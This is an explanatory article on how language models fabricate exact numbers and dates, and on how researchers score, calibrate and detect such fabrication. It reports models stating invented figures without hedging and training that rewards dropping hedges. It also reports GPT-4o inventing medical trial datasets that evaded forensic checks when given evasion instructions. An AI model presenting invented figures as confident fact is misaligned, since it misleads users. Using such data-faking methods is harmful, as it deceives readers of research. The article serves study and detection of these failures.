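In an experiment described in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026), participants rated speakers who gave precise numbers as more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared and helpful than those who approximated, but also as more pedantic. If readers judge chatbots the same way, invented digits make an answer more believable.

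These conventions work between people because a speaker who is unsure will often choose a round number. Models don't reliably follow them, at least when interpreting numbers. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would take "$51" as exact more often than "$50", as people do. The models didn't reproduce this pattern, and the results included a strong preference for exact readings of round numbers. This is a reason not to assume that a model writes 52 only when it has learned that figure.

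### Known years and invented days

To measure how often models give too much detail, Yona and colleagues took 12,452 factual questions and used a language model to add coarser correct answers to each. For a person born in Westcliff-on-Sea, for example, "Essex" and "England" also counted as correct. Accepting these coarser answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 percentage points, because a model that lacked the exact answer usually gave a specific wrong one.

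The researchers then sampled several replies to each question and had a model state only what the replies had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the smaller PaLM 2 model, the method cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%, and the model abstained on only 7% of questions. Methods that relied on "I don't know" cut wrong answers by a similar amount, but the model abstained on about 20% of questions, including some where it could have given a partial answer.

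Some of that partial knowledge may be guesswork. Yona and colleagues point out that a country is easier to guess from a person's name than a city is.

Years of birth are harder to guess than countries of birth. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four open models when and where prominent people were born and died. They then removed any detail finer than a fixed level from every date and regraded the answers. For each model, they picked the level that scored best under their scoring rule.

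| Model | Detail kept | Correct as written | Correct after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 13.8% | 87.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Year | 38.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year | 50.0% | 83.3% |

Nearly three fifths of the dates that Ministral first got wrong became correct once the day and month were removed. LFM's improvement is less informative, since a model can often guess the century from a name or profession. The figures may also overstate the problem slightly, because Ellinger and Groh marked any full date wrong when the reference data gave only a year, even though the day might have been correct.

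Always giving only the year would waste the exact dates that a model does know. Ellinger and Groh therefore use a score that rewards detail but penalises errors. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0. A correct date scores

log(1,000 ÷ y) ÷ log(1,000 × 365)

where y is the number of years that the answer leaves open. An answer that narrows the date only to a millennium scores zero. A century scores 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and an exact day 1.

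This gives a threshold for adding detail, much like the threshold for answering at all. If the year is certain to be right, giving only the year scores 0.54. Adding a day that has a probability p of being right gives an expected score of p − (1 − p), which is higher than 0.54 only when p is above 77%. For someone like Bils, where the model can only guess the day, the full date would score almost −1 on average.

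Ellinger and Groh found that telling the models to give the most detailed answer they could rely on did little, raising accuracy on dates by only one point for Ministral and seven for Gemma. They got better results by sampling 20 replies to each question and training the model to directly give the most detailed value that at least 16 of the replies shared. Ministral's average score on dates, multiplied by 100, rose from −24 to 30, compared with 15 when every date was cut to the year.

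For Gemma, the largest of the four, cutting every date to the year gave a score of 30, while training gave only 16. The training, which teaches models to share partial knowledge, also taught Gemma to guess at some questions it should have declined. On a set of questions about other kinds of facts, the original model's reply was better than the trained model's in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the original model had declined to answer and the trained model answered wrongly.

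### Whether an answer's appearance reveals an error

Each extra digit in an answer is another chance to be wrong, but a model will also give many digits when it has learned an official count exactly. Suppose a model has learned 40 of 100 such counts and doesn't round them. If it fabricates full-length figures for the other 60, 60% of its unrounded answers are wrong. If it gives rounded estimates for those 60 instead, all of its unrounded answers are right. How suspicious a reader should be of an unrounded figure therefore depends on whether the model rounds its answer when it hasn't learned the exact count.

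The closest evidence about such habits comes from asking models for random numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models assigned to each whole number in a range, and compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, the models chose multiples of 10 about as often as they would if every number were equally likely, but afterwards they almost never chose them. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, one version of Gemma chose 17 practically every time. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini favoured 47, 57, 42 and 73 when choosing from 1 to 100.

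A request for a random number invites one that looks random, but a question about a castle's visitors doesn't, so models that avoid round numbers in the first case may not avoid them in the second. The training text also favors rounder figures. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, note that numbers ending in 5 appear there more often than numbers ending in 7. These results don't show whether an invented visitor count is more likely to end in 0, 5 or 7.

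In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew towards small digits in a large training corpus. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models overused small digits, and in Mistral-7B's wrong answers the first incorrect digit was skewed even more towards small values.

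Shao and colleagues also switched off the few neurons most specific to the digit 1. This corrected up to 5% of a model's answers on a task, but it must have made some correct answers wrong, because overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The bias seems real, but it explains few of the errors. The experiments also cover calculation by small models, where a wrong digit is an arithmetic error rather than an invented fact.

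None of these studies links an answer's digits or rounding to errors on factual questions, and none tests whether naming a source makes an answer more or less reliable. Models can name a real source for a wrong figure, as with the visitor count for Edinburgh Castle, and they can also invent the source. A named source is useful because a reader can look it up, but until someone does, it is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

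Researchers have tested confident wording directly. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions, and compared answers that contained phrases like "I am certain" with answers that contained phrases like "it might be". They used Yule's Y, a measure that is 1 if all the confident answers are right and all the hedged ones wrong, 0 if wording and correctness are unrelated, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. For example, if 40 of 50 confident answers are right and 40 of 50 hedged answers are wrong, Y is

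(√(40 × 40) − √(10 × 10)) ÷ (√(40 × 40) + √(10 × 10)) = 0.6

The results covered nearly the whole range from 1 to −1. For the same questions, they also changed a lot with the situation the researchers told the models to imagine, such as being an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. A reader who doesn't know how a particular model uses "certainly" in a particular setting can therefore learn little from the word.

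A lack of hedging is no better a sign that an answer is correct. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge was in a wrong answer, almost nine in ten of its errors had none.

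Training probably contributes to this. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on reward models, which score replies during training in place of human judges. The reward models gave higher scores to plain statements than to confidently worded ones, and negative scores to hedged ones. A model trained on such scores learns to leave out words like "perhaps" even when it has not learned the fact.

### Final digits in large collections

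A single invented number may look ordinary, but hundreds of them can show a pattern. Investigators of scientific fraud use such patterns to find made-up data, and some have applied their tests to data from language models. In one case, researchers had GPT-4 produce results for an eye surgery trial that never took place. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, two experts who examined the data found that too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8.

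A common way to check final digits is the chi-square test. If ages are spread over several decades, each final digit should appear about equally often. Suppose a dataset has 250 ages, so each digit should appear about 25 times, but 7 and 8 appear 45 times each and the other eight digits 20 times each. For each digit, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum is

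2 × (20² ÷ 25) + 8 × (5² ÷ 25) = 40

Chance alone would produce a sum above 16.9 only 5% of the time, and a sum of 40 or more less than once in 10,000 tries. With only ten ages in roughly the same proportions, the sum would be about 1.6, far below 16.9. With one age, the expected count of each digit is 0.1 and the sum is 9 whichever digit the age ends in, so the test can't give any information about a single answer.

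The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* describes a similar check on the second and third digits of two variables in the fake surgery data. Those digits did not occur in equal proportions either. Its author did not use Benford's law because it doesn't apply to such data. The law suits data that span several powers of ten, such as town populations, whereas most clinical measurements fall within a narrow range.

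Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, looked for signs of fabrication in 12 datasets that they had GPT-4o invent. Of 304 tests, 103 found something suspicious, and repeated final digits accounted for only seven of these. Other signs included patients' names that didn't match their recorded sex, elective operations at weekends, and a complete absence of missing values. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding detection and used them to produce 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests flagged a problem in these, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

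These models were inventing data on request, so the results don't show what digits a model uses when it answers a factual question. A tester could find out by collecting a model's wrong numerical answers and comparing their final digits with those in the answer key. Even a clear pattern would help only a little with individual answers. Suppose 30% of a model's figures are invented, and 18% of the invented figures end in 7, compared with 10% of the remembered ones. An answer ending in 7 would then have a 44% chance of being invented, which is not high enough to reject it. Genuine data can also fail these tests, because people round measurements.

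### Asking for a range

A tester can ask a model for a range that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value, instead of using the digits in its answer to guess how much it knows. Over many questions, 95% of these ranges should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the *coverage*.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test of this kind. It uses questions from a school science competition that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole power of ten, which for the pennies is 10¹³. The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges at several levels of confidence. They used 500 questions for testing and another 500 for correcting the ranges.

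Ranges that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time on average. Asking the models for a higher confidence level also barely changed how often their ranges contained the truth. GPT-4o-mini's ranges did so 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer draws on only some of the possibilities supported by the information in the model, and that these differ from one answer to the next. The range given would then cover nearly all of those possibilities and leave out the rest. This would explain why coverage stays flat as the requested level rises, but they treat it as an assumption, and other explanations would fit the same results.

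In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (April 2026) reported even lower coverage for eleven models, including much more capable ones. They wrote 400 questions from four sources: a personality survey, an American health survey, international health statistics, and job data from the website Glassdoor. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from the raw data and chose statistics that did not appear word for word in published sources.

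The models' 95% ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5), but letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help. On the American health survey, the estimates were also too low overall, with a median estimate of 18% and a median true value of 40%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with FermiEval's because ranges in FermiEval can only start and end at whole powers of ten. Even the range from 10¹² to 10¹³ allows for a tenfold difference, while a percentage range such as 23% to 27% leaves far less room for error. Both studies still found that the models' ranges were much too narrow, and a narrow range that the model's knowledge doesn't support is a form of fabricated precision.

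### Scoring and correcting the ranges

Coverage alone is a poor target, because a model could reach 100% by answering every question with an enormous range. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses:

score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which it misses

Here α is the accepted chance that the range misses the truth, and lower scores are better. If the range contains the truth, its score is its width. If it misses, each unit of distance between the range and the truth adds 10 points for an 80% range (α = 0.2) and 200 points for a 99% range (α = 0.01).

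*Conformal prediction* corrects the ranges by checking how far they missed on questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives 80% ranges, each two powers of ten wide, for nine such questions. The tester measures how far each true value lies outside its range, and records a negative number if it lies inside.

| Questions | Position of the true value | Distance outside | Score before | Score after widening |
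|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Middle of the range | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Edge of the range | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Just outside | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | Further outside | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| 1 | Far outside | 5 | 52 | 36 |

The ranges contain only five of the nine true values, or 56%. To find the correction, the tester multiplies the target, 0.8, by the number of questions plus one, 10. The result is 8, so the tester takes the eighth smallest distance, which is 2, and extends every range by two powers of ten at each end. The wider ranges contain eight of the nine true values, and the average score improves from 12 to 9.3.

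The tester then applies the same extension to new questions. If these are of the same kind as the first nine, the ranges will contain the truth at least 80% of the time on average, but this guarantee doesn't apply to each question separately. The correction widens ranges that were already good, as the first two rows of the table show, and can leave every range too wide to be useful. In the example, the top of each range was 100 times the bottom before the correction and a million times the bottom afterwards.

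On FermiEval, conformal prediction brought coverage close to the requested levels. At the 99% level, it cut the average score from 293 to 119, according to the paper's table. That is a 59% reduction, although the abstract gives 54%. Most of the gain came from avoiding the heavy penalty for misses.

Hobor and colleagues had answers on very different scales, from percentages to salaries, so they couldn't add the same amount to every range. Instead, they measured each error as a multiple of the width of the model's own range. The corrected range typically extended 2 to 5 of these widths on each side of the estimate. They describe this as making the ranges 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula makes them 4 to 10 times as wide. With a correction of 3 widths, an estimate of 25% with a range of 23% to 27% would get a new range of 13% to 37%.

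### Estimates and memories

Both studies asked for estimates, whereas most closed-book tests of fabrication ask for facts that a model has to remember. A model can use the sizes of Pennsylvania and a penny to work out roughly how many pennies would cover the state, but it has to remember that 8,282 UN Volunteers served in 2019.

In a small additional experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search unexpectedly increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates by 140% and of Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. The researchers had deliberately chosen statistics that a model couldn't simply look up, whereas search should normally help with a published fact.

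A range is also a poor way to express a half-remembered fact. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right that the number of volunteers was 8,282, and otherwise knows only that it was between 5,000 and 12,000. A 95% range with an equal chance of missing on either side would run from about 5,440 to 11,560. That range is accurate, but it leaves out the model's best information, the 60% chance that the number is exactly 8,282. The answer "Probably 8,282, but I'm only about 60% sure" would be more useful.

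The coverage figures therefore don't show how often a range for a remembered fact would miss the correct value. Models are probably overconfident about these ranges too, given how poorly they chose when to answer SimpleQA's questions under a stated penalty. But neither study measured overconfidence for ranges on recall questions. A tester could measure it by asking for ranges on numerical questions from a test such as SimpleQA Verified and counting how many contain the answer key's value.

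Conformal prediction could also correct those ranges, but it needs enough recall questions with known answers, and it works awkwardly when a model's recall is exact for some facts and very poor for others. Epstein and colleagues' version would add the same margin to a reliably recalled year as to a wild guess. Hobor and colleagues' version multiplies the width of the stated range. If a model gives the single figure 2,111,532 as its whole range, the width is zero, so multiplying it cannot extend the range to 2,111,578.

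## Repeated answers and the model's own probabilities

A tester can also learn how much a model knows about a fact by asking the same question several times. Learned answers tend to stay the same, while invented ones tend to change. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

A model builds an answer out of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program picks one partly at random, which is why repeated answers can change. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare two sentence openings in *SelfCheckGPT*. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability because Messi is famous. After "John Smith is a", the probability may spread over many professions, so repeated answers name different ones.

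The chance that two answers match is the sum of the squares of each possible answer's probability. If a model guesses a birthday and every date is equally likely, that chance is 365 × (1/365)², or 0.3%. If the model gives one date a probability of 90%, two answers match at least 81% of the time. A match between two birthdays is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model favours that date. A match on a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence, because two blind guesses match half the time.

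The method needs some randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so it would repeat an invented date as consistently as a correct one.

Repeating a question can also reveal that a correct answer was made up, which checking it against an answer key can't do. If a model gives ten different birthdays for the same person and the first happens to be right, the grader marks that answer correct, but the other nine show that the model was guessing.

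### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people. It wrote each passage at a temperature of zero, then 20 more about the same person at a temperature of 1. In one version of SelfCheckGPT, their method for detecting fabrication, they prompt a language model to answer whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence from the first passage. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. If a sentence gets 15 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers, its average score is 0.75, which suggests that GPT-3 made it up.

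People had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly false. Manakul and colleagues report that their method was considerably better at finding these sentences than methods that used GPT-3's token probabilities. Ranking sentences by those probabilities still found false sentences with an average precision of 83%, compared with 73% for a random order.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the idea into a single number for each question. They sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The *semantic entropy* is then

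entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one group. If a tester can't see the model's probabilities, the share of the ten answers in each group works about as well. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30.

The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines confabulation, or fabrication, as answering without enough knowledge, so an invented answer counts even if it happens to be correct.

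Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect method scores 100%. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 69.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

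An AUROC of 79% still allows many mistakes. A detector that flags 70% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones would score roughly that. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that detector flags 210 wrong answers and 175 right ones, so only about 55% of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 615 it doesn't flag, 90 are wrong.

These scores measure how well a method finds wrong answers, which is not quite the same as finding fabrications. A learned error that the model repeats every time counts as a miss, although semantic entropy is not designed to detect such errors. If the model fabricates an answer that happens to be right, flagging it counts as a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

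The grouping step can fail when answers differ in how exact they are. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered 1 October 1998, which fits the reference answer of 1998. Some of its other answers gave the full date and some only the year. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

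Later implementations change the grouping step. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a set of tests for hallucination detectors, keeps the two-way rule but applies it with a different model than some earlier versions used. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a version that turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers with similar lists. This risks grouping different counts or dates together, because two sentences that differ by a single digit may get almost the same list.

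### Ten answers to a numerical question

A tester has to decide when two numerical answers count as the same. Suppose a tester asks a model ten times how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 and gets 8,282 three times, 8,333 twice, and 8,210, 8,300, 7,500, 6,500 and 12,000 once each.

Exact matching puts the ten answers into seven groups, with an entropy of 1.83, not far below the maximum of 2.30. By this measure the model seems to know very little, although seven of the answers lie between 8,210 and 8,333.

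Grouping by tolerance takes this closeness into account. With a 1% tolerance around 8,282, those seven answers form one group, the other three stay separate, and the entropy falls to 0.94. But the result depends on which answer the tester starts from. If the first answer is 8,333, the 8,210 is 1.5% away and forms its own group, and the entropy rises to 1.23. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each group. That is enough for meanings, because if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. But two numbers can both be within 1% of a third without being within 1% of each other, as 8,210 and 8,333 are here. A simple remedy is to sort the answers and measure every distance from the middle one.

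The third option does not require grouping the answers. The tester takes the natural logarithm of each answer and calculates the standard deviation, which is 0.144 here. The answers therefore typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of e^0.144, or about 1.15. A single answer can dominate this measure. Here, removing the answer of 12,000 lowers the factor to 1.08.

The three methods disagree most when a model has learned only part of a number. Suppose the tester also asks two models ten times each how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The first gives ten different answers, all between 2,111,061 and 2,111,923. The second model's answers range from 1.2 to 3.8 million.

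| Ten answers | Entropy, exact matching | Entropy, 1% tolerance | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Volunteers | 1.83 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Castle, all beginning 2,111 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.0001 |
| Castle, from 1.2 to 3.8 million | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.43 |
| The same number ten times | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The factor distinguishes all four cases. Exact matching gives both castle models the worst possible result, although the first has apparently learned a lot and the second very little. The 1% tolerance gives the first model a perfect result, even though its last three digits are invented.

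Repeated answers can therefore show which digits a model has learned, which a single answer can't. When the tester rounds the first model's answers to the nearest thousand, six become 2,112,000 and four become 2,111,000. Rounded to the nearest ten thousand, all ten become 2,110,000, so the answers support "about 2.11 million" but nothing more precise. Rounding works better than comparing digits from the left, because 1,999,980 and 2,000,015 are almost equal but have different first digits. Rounding can still separate close answers that fall on either side of a boundary, so the tester should also check the spread.

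The logarithmic scale suits quantities but not dates. The years 1492 and 1515 differ by a factor of about 1.015, as do the quantities 8,210 and 8,333. The tester should measure differences between dates in years and differences between small counts in units.

### Reading uncertainty from a single answer

Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and the answers serve only to estimate probabilities that the model has already calculated. A tester who can see those probabilities needs only one answer.

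The simplest measure is the probability of the token the model generated. Another is the entropy over all possible tokens at that step, which uses the same formula as semantic entropy. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a sentence about whether the Bank of Canada will raise, cut or hold interest rates. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. It would be close to zero if one word had nearly all the probability.

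Suppose a model writes 2,111,578 as three tokens, "2", "111" and "578". It gives the first two tokens probabilities close to 1, but gives all 1,000 possible endings the same probability. The entropy is then about 0 for the first two tokens and 6.9 for the third, so a single answer is enough to show that the model's uncertainty is in the last three digits.

Averaging can hide this. If the number is one token in a sentence of 20 and the others have near-zero entropy, the average entropy is only 0.35. Token entropy also rises when probability is split between two phrasings of the same fact, which is the problem semantic entropy was designed to avoid. Asking for only the number reduces both problems.

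*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the Entropy Production Rate (EPR), the average token entropy of an answer. EPR is calculated from only the most probable tokens at each step, because commercial services reveal few of the others. A second version, WEPR, learns how much weight to give each rank of token from answers already marked right or wrong. It also includes the highest values in the answer, so one very uncertain token can get the answer flagged.

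The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using the top 15 tokens at each step. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models. SelfCheckGPT used ten extra answers per question.

| Questions | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70–81% | 75–81% | 82–86% |
| WebQuestions | 59–66% | 63–68% | 65–73% |
| A company's annual report | 64–80% | 73–91% | 82–94% |

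WEPR beat SelfCheckGPT for every model on every question set, and took about 80 microseconds to calculate a score, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT. WEPR had learned its weights from TriviaQA, so its lower results on WebQuestions, another set of general factual questions, better indicate how it would do on a new test. Moslonka and colleagues also used the variant of SelfCheckGPT that compares sentences by similarity, which may be poor at detecting a changed digit.

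They don't report separate results for numerical answers. The closest result is in the last row, which is based on 50 questions about an 81-page annual report. The models answered with and without the relevant pages, and the detectors had to identify the answers written without those pages. This test shows whether a model was given the document, not whether it had learned a figure in training.

Entropy calculated from only the top tokens could be far too low when a model invents digits. For one Mistral model, the tokens outside the top ten usually had a combined probability of less than 1 in 10,000. But if a model gives 1,000 three-digit endings the same probability, the top 15 hold only 1.5% of the total. They contribute 15 × 0.001 × 6.9, or about 0.10, to the entropy, and the true value is 6.9. A model that gives one ending a probability of 98% and another 2% has about the same score, so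 a pure guess could look like near-certainty. Real guesses are rarely spread so evenly, and the problem doesn't arise for models that write one digit at a time. A tester can also check how much probability the top tokens leave out.

The Calibrated Entropy Score, or CES, combines the average and the maximum in a fixed formula. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first collect the token entropies from a reference set of answers. They then calculate

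CES = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

where F is the share of reference tokens with an entropy no higher than the given value. If an answer's average is above 70% of the reference tokens and its highest value is above 99% of them, its score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83. The reference set can contain only correct answers or, if nobody has marked them, all the answers.

In May 2026, the researchers reported results for ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination of model and question set. CES without marked answers outperformed the other method in 67% of its comparisons with 16 methods. Its performance across the experiment did not differ significantly from that of semantic entropy, although CES needs only one answer. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and two sets of mathematical word problems,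 SVAMP and GSM8K.

| Model and questions | CES | Average entropy alone | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 63.6% | 62.2% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, NQ-Open | 70.0% | 69.6% | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SVAMP | 69.2% | 69.4% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 66.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 71.9% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 70.9% |
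| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Open | 56.8% | 57.4% | 54.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SVAMP | 79.2% | 78.1% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 66.8% | 52.5% | 70.2% |

All four methods did much worse on most of these tests than the 79% that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy. The comparison is loose because the models, prompts and grading differed, but 79% is not a safe expectation for a new model on a new test. CES improves little on the average entropy, which is much simpler, and does slightly worse in half of these rows.

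The word problems have numerical answers, but they test calculation rather than memory. CES may do worse when the answer is only a date or a count. Villani and colleagues warn that it loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens, and "8,282" is only a few tokens long. They also tested the method on the same 500 answers that supplied its reference values, so the results may slightly overstate its performance.

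### Signals inside the model

Testers with full access to a model can look for signs of knowledge before it writes anything. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. They asked mainly two small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

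In all four subjects, some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The unknown-name signal responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

These signals affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It refused far less often when they blocked that signal. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Strengthening the unknown-name signal also made the model refuse a question about a famous player.

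Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the model normally fetch facts connected with a name and carry them to where the answer begins, and the unknown-name signal weakens those components' attention to the name. The interventions were strong, at about twice the size of the model's own internal state, and had less effect in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions show that the signal can control refusal, but ordinary changes in it may matter less.

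Anthropic's 2025 study of its Claude model found a similar mechanism, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits for known names could override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. Claude at first declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but began to hallucinate after the researchers artificially activated signals of familiarity.

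A model can learn a great deal about Edinburgh Castle without learning how many people visited it in 2018. If familiarity with the castle stops the model from refusing to answer, it will give a made-up figure. This would help explain why models fabricate exact details about well-known subjects, though neither study tested it. Both examined whether the model recognised the subject of a question, whereas a test of exact figures needs a signal for each fact.

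### Stable errors and unstable knowledge

All these methods treat uncertainty as a sign of fabrication, so they miss wrong answers that a model gives confidently. If its training text contained a false date often enough, the model will repeat that date in all ten answers with a token entropy near zero. Most such errors are copied from the training text rather than fabricated. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect them, and both Moslonka and colleagues and Villani and colleagues list them among their limitations.

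A model can also invent the same figure repeatedly. One version of Gemma chose 17 practically every time Ansari asked for a random number from 1 to 30. If a model similarly favored 17 for games played in a season, it might give that answer ten times in a row for a player it had never learned anything about. In the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to 14% of questions after withdrawing those that disagreed. Some of those pairs probably matched by luck, and more samples would have revealed disagreement, but repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

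Rewording the question may expose some invented answers that a model repeats when the wording stays the same, because a habit tied to one wording may not carry over to another. Pesaranghader and Li give a hypothetical example in which a model puts a company's second-quarter profit at $3.7 billion under one wording and $4.1 billion under another. Rewording would not expose a false number that the model has learned well, because the model would give the same number each time.

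The opposite failure occurs when a model answers inconsistently on a task it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test released in November, measures this with 544 easy questions. The questions come in groups of four close variants and cover skills such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

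The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They solved every group at least once in four tries, but on average they solved only 85.8% of groups on all four. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). For the weakest of the 18, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it on all four tries was 80 percentage points.

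Much of the drop for the best models comes from requiring all four answers to be correct. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four tries in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Models also look less reliable on these questions than they would on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

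None of this measures recall of dates or counts, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the same thing can happen with a remembered fact. Suppose a model gives the right year 80% of the time and various other years otherwise. If it is asked ten times, all ten answers will be right only 11% of the time, so a tester who requires full agreement will usually conclude that the model is guessing. At least six will be right 97% of the time. The size of the largest group of matching answers is therefore a better sign of knowledge than unanimity, as long as the question has enough possible answers to make six matching guesses unlikely.

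## From test questions to ordinary use

Closed-book tests switch off web search, which many chatbots now use. Haas and colleagues found that models with search answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. For the original SimpleQA, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite an accuracy of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search, compared with the 38% that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o without it. GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

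These scores may understate how often models with search fabricate exact facts in ordinary use. SimpleQA's questions are unusually easy to look up because OpenAI kept only those whose answers two people had already found online. The answer to a user's question may not be online, or it may be deep inside a long PDF or next to several similar figures. The question may also have more than one reasonable meaning.

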